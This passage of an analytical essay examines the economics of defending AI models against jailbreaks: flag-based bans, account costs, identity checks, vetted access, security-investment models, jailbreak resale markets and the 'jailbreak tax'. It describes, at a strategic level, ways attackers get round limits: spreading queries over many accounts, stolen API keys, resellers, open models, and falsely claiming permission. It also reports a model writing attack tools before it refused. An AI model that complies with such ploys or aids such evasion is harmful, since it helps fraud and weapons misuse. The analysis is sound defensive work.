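Even the looser rule adds $66,000 to a search that cost $330, a 200-fold increase. The provider needs hardly any extra computation because its safeguards already produce the flags. No defence that runs more computation on each query comes close to this. If only 10% of queries caused a flag, the cost would still increase 40-fold.

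Bans do much less against short searches. A person who gets an answer within 71 attempts may never reach 100 flags. A skilled tester who needs only two or three candidates, like the one in FAR.AI's study, might finish with a handful of accounts. The model may also refuse many requests in these searches without any safeguard recording a flag, so the table probably overstates their cost. Account records are therefore most useful against attackers who rely on a very large number of attempts rather than skill.

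Bans also raise the cost of finding a jailbreak much more than the cost of using it. Someone with a finished jailbreak is flagged only when it fails. If it works half the time and every failure is flagged, a ban after ten flags still allows about ten answers per account, at $2 each. If 1,000 people share the result of the $66,000 search, the search costs $66 per person.

### The price of a new account

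The $20 per account in this calculation matters as much as the number of flags. If accounts are free and an attacker can open one with a dollar's worth of effort, a ban after 100 flags adds only $3,300 to the cost of AISI's search.

Many websites make automated sign-ups harder with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. *COGNITION* (2025) measured the cost of solving CAPTCHAs with AI models. Each success cost less than 10 cents for the types that models handled well. Six harder types cost 10 to 100 times as much, or very roughly $1 to $10. For 3,300 accounts, the easy types would add at most $330 and the hard ones roughly $3,300 to $33,000. Models have improved since those tests, so the hard types may now be cheaper to solve.

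A refundable deposit, like the bonds that Camp and Liu discuss, would separate honest users from attackers more sharply. If each banned user lost a $100 deposit, 3,300 bans would cost the attacker $330,000. Honest customers would get their money back unless the provider banned them by mistake. A service that wants millions of casual users would lose many of them if it required a deposit, but it could require one only for its most capable models.

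### Honest users with many flags

People whose legitimate work looks dangerous are in a similar position to Laurie and Clayton's businesses with large amounts of email. Suppose an ordinary customer sends 50 queries a day and the safeguards flag 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's trial of its latest system. That customer would get ten flags in about 400 days. A toxicologist who sends as many queries but has 5% of them flagged would get ten flags in four days and 100 in 40 days.

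If flags never expired, almost every account would eventually be banned, so old flags have to expire. A provider can also pause an account until the next day instead of closing it. If the pause began after ten flags in a day, the toxicologist, who averages 2.5 flags a day, would rarely reach that limit. AISI's search would need 1,100 accounts for a month, which would cost $22,000. That is a thirtieth of the cost under a permanent ban after ten flags, but still 67 times the search's original cost.

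The limit could also depend on the account's history, as in Liu and Camp's scheme. A new account might be paused after three flags, and an account with two years of ordinary use might be paused after thirty. This would make new accounts less useful to attackers without changing much for established customers. It would also burden new users with legitimate reasons to ask questions that get flagged, such as a toxicologist who had just signed up.

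Whatever the limit, a person should review the case before the provider permanently closes a long-standing account. At five minutes per case, a reviewer could handle about 100 a day, which is enough for occasional mistakes but not for 3,300 throwaway accounts. The provider could let software close new accounts and reserve the reviewer's time for customers who would lose an established one.

### Ways round account limits

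An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts so that none collects many flags. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring batches of traffic as well as single exchanges. On the imaginary service, the safeguards normally flag about 500 queries a day. A search that added 330,000 flags over a month would raise that to 11,500 a day, which staff would surely notice even if every account looked innocent. On a service a thousand times larger, the same search would add only about 2% to the usual number of flags. Its operators would have to find the search another way, such as by looking for accounts that send similar prompts or share payment details.

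Attackers can also use someone else's access or get it from an illegal reseller. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked the falling cost of AI-assisted hacking partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The security company Sophos, in *AI Security 2026*, describes attackers who targeted databases holding the keys that companies use to reach AI providers. The attacks began within 36 hours of the public disclosure of a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many providers' models.

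Attackers can use stolen access to get around account records, just as they used hijacked computers to get around proof of work. The attacker avoids the price of a new account and gets the owner's good reputation, while the owner pays the bill and may lose the account. If the owner is a business that sends a million queries a month, its own queries could also produce enough flags to hide a short search. A provider can limit the damage by comparing each account with its own past. If a shop's customer-service account suddenly produces flags about biology, someone else is probably using it.

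A reseller mixes many people's queries in the same accounts, so a ban affects the reseller and all its customers, and the attacker's own flags matter less. But the reseller has to pass on the cost of replacing accounts, so frequent bans should still make resold access more expensive for every customer.

Finally, the provider can't flag a search run on an open model, but it will still flag some attempts if the attacker has to test many of the resulting prompts on the real target.

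### Bans, identity checks and vetted access

AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans. On standard accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban, which Davies and colleagues count as a limitation of their results. Anthropic and OpenAI have reproduced the attack with AISI and are working on ways to stop it. Davies and colleagues also note that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to resist less skilled attackers, who may have fewer queries and less time to develop an attack.

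No published test shows how many flags it takes to lose an account with either company, or how soon a ban follows. Keeping the number secret makes sense, because an attacker who knew it could stop just short, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how much bans add to the price of a search. In a useful test, AISI's researchers would use ordinary accounts and count how many they lost before the search succeeded.

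Identity checks make each replacement account harder to get. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify a government-issued identity document before using some of its most advanced models through the API, and it let each document verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under this rule, an attacker who loses 3,300 accounts within 90 days needs 3,300 different documents. Stolen and forged documents are for sale, but few people can get thousands that pass the check, so it is simpler to use a stolen account that has already been verified.

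Vetted access can help the toxicologist. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, opened in February 2026, lets security professionals who verify their identity do defensive work with fewer restrictions. This resembles Liu and Camp's easy puzzle for known senders, except that the provider checks credentials instead of waiting for users to build a good record. The provider can then set stricter limits for everyone else, because fewer of the people who hit those limits will have a legitimate reason.

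A vetted account is also more valuable to steal than an ordinary one. If vetted accounts are allowed 100 flags a day instead of ten, AISI's search would need 110 of them for a month instead of 1,100 ordinary accounts. If the provider removes the classifier for vetted users, an attacker needs only one vetted account. These accounts therefore need closer monitoring and stronger login security than others, even though the provider trusts their owners more.

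## When a higher attack cost deters

A ban after 100 flags could add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of AISI's $330 search. Whether that would stop an attacker depends on what they expect to gain from the jailbreak and what they could do without it.

### Cost to break

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. By this measure, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from an attacker who only wants money. Schechter adds in a footnote that this protection fails if the attacker can spread the cost over ten or more thefts, which a universal jailbreak allows.

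Schechter suggested using rewards to measure the cost to break a product. If a company can buy a working exploit for a rival's product for $5,000, a criminal could too, so the cost to break it is at most $5,000. If the company offers $5,000 for every flaw in its own product and fixes each one until the reports stop, it can claim a cost of at least $5,000. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody found one. This is evidence of a minimum cost, but only for a prototype too strict for everyday use.

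Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculated what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another. They assumed that each use has the same chance of exposing the exploit to defenders, who then fix the flaw. The expected number of uses is one divided by that chance, so

value of exploit = (chance of success × gain − chance of conviction × penalty) ÷ chance of exposure per use.

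An exploit is worth $500 if each use earns $5 on average, after allowing for failures and convictions, and one use in 100 exposes it. Doubling the chance of exposure halves the exploit's value to $250, even if the police never catch anybody.

A thief avoids this limit by attacking many victims at once, before defenders can fix the flaw. A jailbreaker with forty questions ready could similarly ask them all within an hour, and fixing the flaw a day later would then do little good.

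### Attacks that work but do not pay

Many attacks that are technically easy hardly ever happen. About a fifth of people use a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet nothing like a fifth of people have their accounts robbed. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by the way most online criminals work. They attack huge numbers of strangers without knowing who is vulnerable, so an attack has to pay on average:

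profit = chance that the bank does not step in × total expected gain from everyone attacked − cost of attacking them all.

Knowing the names of people's dogs may get an attacker into a few bank accounts, but finding out those names for a million people costs more than the accounts would bring in. Careless users therefore escape harm as long as there are too few of them to make the attack profitable.

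Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* shows how hard it is for an attacker to pick out profitable victims before attacking. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everybody else. Even a successful break-in may earn little, because banks can reverse most transfers. Herley cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

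A jailbreak may help a fraudster write a better message, but the fraudster still has to find victims and collect the money. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) describes a spam campaign that earned $2,800 from 350 million emails. Personalising the emails might have made them 4.5 times as effective, but would have been worthwhile only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. At one cent per answer, having a language model write every email would cost 500 times that limit. The spammer could afford one jailbroken answer to use as a template, but not a $10,000 search for the jailbreak.

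### Three attackers and three prices

The same reasoning shows which attackers a given price would stop. Suppose a mass fraudster earns 5 cents per use of a jailbreak and gets 10,000 uses before the provider blocks it, so the jailbreak is worth $500 to them. If a skilled criminal group earns $2,000 per use and gets 100 uses, the same jailbreak is worth $200,000 to the group.

The formula does not work for someone who wants to kill many people, because they are not trying to make a profit. Schechter and Smith treat terrorists separately for this reason, and add that terrorists probably believe they have less to lose if caught. Such an attacker's limit is their budget. The table gives one $50,000 and another, a well-funded organisation, $5 million. All these figures are fictitious.

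| Attacker | Value of jailbreak, or budget | Jailbreak costs $100 | Costs $10,000 | Costs $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraudster | $500 | goes ahead | deterred | deterred |
| Skilled criminal group | $200,000 | goes ahead | goes ahead | deterred |
| Lone attacker seeking mass harm | $50,000 | goes ahead | goes ahead | cannot afford it |
| Organisation seeking mass harm | $5,000,000 | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |

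FAR.AI's average prices for a universal jailbreak were about $58 and $278 on the two weaker models it tested, close to the lowest price in the table. Raising the cost of those jailbreaks to $10,000 would be a large improvement by most measures in security research, but it would stop only the fraudster among these four attackers. Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons exist mainly because of the last two attackers in the table.

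Faster detection also changes the first two rows. If the provider blocked jailbreaks after a tenth as many uses, the jailbreak would be worth $50 to the fraudster and $20,000 to the criminal group. The fraudster would then give up even if the attack cost only $100. Faster detection would matter less to someone seeking mass harm, who may need only one set of answers.

### Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit

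A provider also has to decide how much protection is worth paying for. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, describe a firm that can spend an amount z on extra security. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra spending and S(z) the chance that it succeeds with it. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The firm chooses z to maximise

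net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the danger by less than the one before. For two broad families of curves with this property, they prove that the best amount to spend is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL.

Suppose an attack is certain to succeed without extra security, the loss L from a successful attack is $400,000, and spending z dollars on security lowers the chance of success to S(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + z/100,000). Spending $100,000 halves the chance of success and cuts the expected loss by $200,000. Spending another $100,000 would cut it by only $67,000 more, so the firm should stop at $100,000, which is 25% of the expected loss without extra security.

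On the imaginary service with a million queries a day, Anthropic's latest system costs $334 a day, or about $122,000 a year, including false refusals. If the 37% limit applies, $122,000 can be the best amount to spend only when the provider would otherwise expect to lose at least $331,000 a year to jailbreaks. Voting over ten altered copies adds about $33 million a year, so the expected loss would have to be at least $89 million a year.

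The 37% limit is only a rule of thumb. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but put the best spending close to 50% of the expected loss. If one condition is relaxed slightly, the best spending can approach 100%. Loeb still recommends the 37% limit "under a wide range of circumstances" and notes that mathematicians have since generalised the model. The original result also assumes that new security has no fixed costs, which is a poor fit for a checker that a provider has to train before it can block anything.

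The model also leaves out deterrence, because it treats the chance of an attack as fixed. Willemson points out that security spending can raise the attacker's costs too, but that it isn't clear how much a given amount of spending raises them. The marginal cost ratio is an attempt to measure this, and it varies enormously between defences.

The model also doesn't cover the worst uses of a jailbreak. It counts only the firm's own losses, and most victims of a chemical attack would have no connection to the AI provider. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because a firm facing one would pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk. A provider can therefore use their model to decide how much to spend on preventing fraud, but not on preventing attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

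### Jailbreaks for sale

Attackers can buy a jailbreak instead of searching for one. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a Russian-speaking criminal who uses the name Trim. In March 2026, Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude on a crime forum and told readers where to buy resold Claude API keys for $4. In June, Trim released an automated tool that scans websites for weaknesses and uses Claude Opus 4.8 for part of the work. The first 50 testers got free access, and Trim was looking for partners to help make money from the tool.

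Maor's employer, Cato Networks, sells security products, and much of the evidence comes from Trim's own posts, so the tool may work less well than it sounds. But other companies describe similar businesses. Google Cloud reports that Xanthorox, a service advertised as having its own model, relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes attack platforms with the jailbreak built in, so customers don't need to know how the jailbreak works.

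Attackers can undo most of the effect of a high price by sharing the cost. If 10,000 customers split the cost of a $1 million jailbreak, each pays $100, and every attacker in the table goes ahead at that price.

Detection limits how far the price can fall. If one use in 1,000 exposes the jailbreak, the seller can expect about 1,000 uses and has to earn $1,000 from each to recover $1 million. If only one use in 100,000 exposes it, $10 per use is enough. A product on open sale is also easier to detect, since the provider's own staff can buy it. Customers with the same tool may also compete for the same victims, which Florêncio and Herley give as another reason attacks are unprofitable.

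### Switching to a weaker model

Attackers can also choose which model to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another. They found that prices varied more than a hundredfold, though the true gap may be smaller. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that when Cisco tested 15 commercial models with attacks lasting several turns of conversation, the success rate ranged from 7.9% on the strongest model to 88.3% on the weakest. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 13 conversations on average for each success on the strongest model and just over one on the weakest.

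A criminal will pay to get past a stronger safeguard only if the model behind it is worth the extra money. Suppose the skilled group would earn $200,000 with the best model, but $120,000 with a weaker one that costs $100 to jailbreak. The group will pay at most $80,100 to jailbreak the best model. If its provider raises the cost of jailbreaking it to $100,000, the group switches to the weaker model and still nets $119,900. The provider has prevented only $80,000 of the $200,000 in crime.

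Improving the weakest models may therefore do more good than improving the strongest. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard under which nobody should be able to reliably get help with weapons or cyberattacks by using well-known jailbreaks or easily found combinations of them. They argue that developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several companies already use.

The weakest option may be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users who run the model themselves can leave out any query-time defence and retrain the model to stop refusing. Cato Networks (2025) found criminals doing this with free models and selling access to the results. Trim's guide suggested renting a server for $3 an hour to run an open model without its restrictions, or about $2,200 for a month of continuous use.

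Making a closed model harder to jailbreak protects almost nobody if an open model answers the same request just as well. Gordon and Loeb describe a similar case, in which a company's plan to sell a division is already close to public knowledge. The information can leak in so many ways that blocking one is hardly worth the money. Query-time defences on a closed model are most valuable when it can do things that open models can't.

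### Worse answers as a hidden cost

A jailbreak that takes little compute may still be less useful to the attacker if it makes the model's answers worse. Researchers call this loss in quality the "jailbreak tax", a term that Nikolić and colleagues helped to establish in 2025. For example, some jailbreaks have the model read and write in code, which makes it harder for the model to answer the question well.

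In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance five Claude models lose when jailbroken. They tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them created by experienced testers, on five multiple-choice science tests. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at decoding disguised questions.

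If the skilled group's earnings fell in proportion to these scores, a $200,000 jailbreak would lose about $66,000 of its value at the smaller model's rate and $15,000 at the larger model's. Providers can expect the tax to deter attackers less as their models improve.

The loss of ability also varies between jailbreaks. Elaborate codes got past Anthropic's classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the models' ability by about a third. Prompts from AISI's automated search got past it 92% to 100% of the time and lowered Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%. An attacker who has the skill to build such a search and a few hundred dollars for queries can therefore use almost all of the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse when arguing that the model is safe to release.

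A real attacker might lose more than these figures suggest. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, but an attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which way works best. The loss was also larger on tests that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent, the average loss was 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no safety restrictions of its own.

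Small losses can also add up over a long project. In Sharma and colleagues' 50-step example, a 2% loss at every step would lower the chance of completing the project from 7.7% to 2.8% for an attacker who can't repeat failed steps.

### What attackers' own records show

The compute required for an automated search matters only to attackers who need one. In August 2026, Cisco Talos's *Keep going bro, you've got this* described prompts and files that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated disguises.

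Refusals often came too late or achieved little. One attacker wanted software to flood websites with traffic, and the model started refusing only after it had written the basic tools. Another attacker's model kept refusing, so they switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) also reports that some attackers seemed to be using stolen company accounts, so they weren't paying for the computation either.

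These results seem to contradict FAR.AI's failure to find any universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT in the cyber domain. The difference in requests probably explains this. FAR.AI chose requests that were meant to be clearly harmful, while many of the attackers asked for things that security professionals also need. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. A model can't find out who owns a server by using more computation. Asking for proof, as OpenAI does before it gives security professionals fewer restrictions, would probably raise these attackers' costs more than extra computation would.

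The records can't show how often such claims work. They come only from attackers who carelessly exposed their files, and more careful ones may use other methods. Some models also required proof of permission and kept refusing without it. The study covers hacking and fraud, so it gives little information about subjects such as biological weapons, where providers run stricter checks.

### Delay, skill and the risk of detection

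A safeguard can be useful even if breaking it costs little money, because attackers also have limited time, patience and ability. Herley criticises the idea that a defence must stop every possible attack to be useful, since most people ignore most security advice and still avoid regular harm.

Cisco Talos found that an attacker's skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Novices could produce malicious tools that partly worked, but they struggled to fix or improve them. The attacker who wanted to flood websites had to keep persuading the model to continue, and understood little of the code it wrote. Another operator had a model build a password-guessing tool that tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. A safeguard that forces people like these to find their own jailbreak may stop them, even if an expert could find one for $100. It will stop fewer of them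 if they can buy a finished product like Trim's.

Delay also gives the provider more time to notice the attacker. If the provider has a 5% chance of detecting the attacker on each day of searching, it has a 79% chance of detecting a 30-day search. This matters most for attackers who seek mass harm, because detection can stop someone whom no realistic price would deter. The provider can close the account and alert the police before the attacker has all the answers. The provider has much less time if the attacker searches on an open model or buys a finished jailbreak.

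The dollar cost of a jailbreak is therefore a poor measure of how well weapons safeguards work. More useful measures would be how many people have the skill to find a jailbreak and how likely the provider is to notice them before they finish. Very little published research measures either.

A provider can also withhold a model if its safeguards are not good enough. Attackers can't jailbreak a model they have no access to, but honest customers can't use it either. Withholding it protects the public only until another company, or an open model, offers the same abilities with weaker safeguards.
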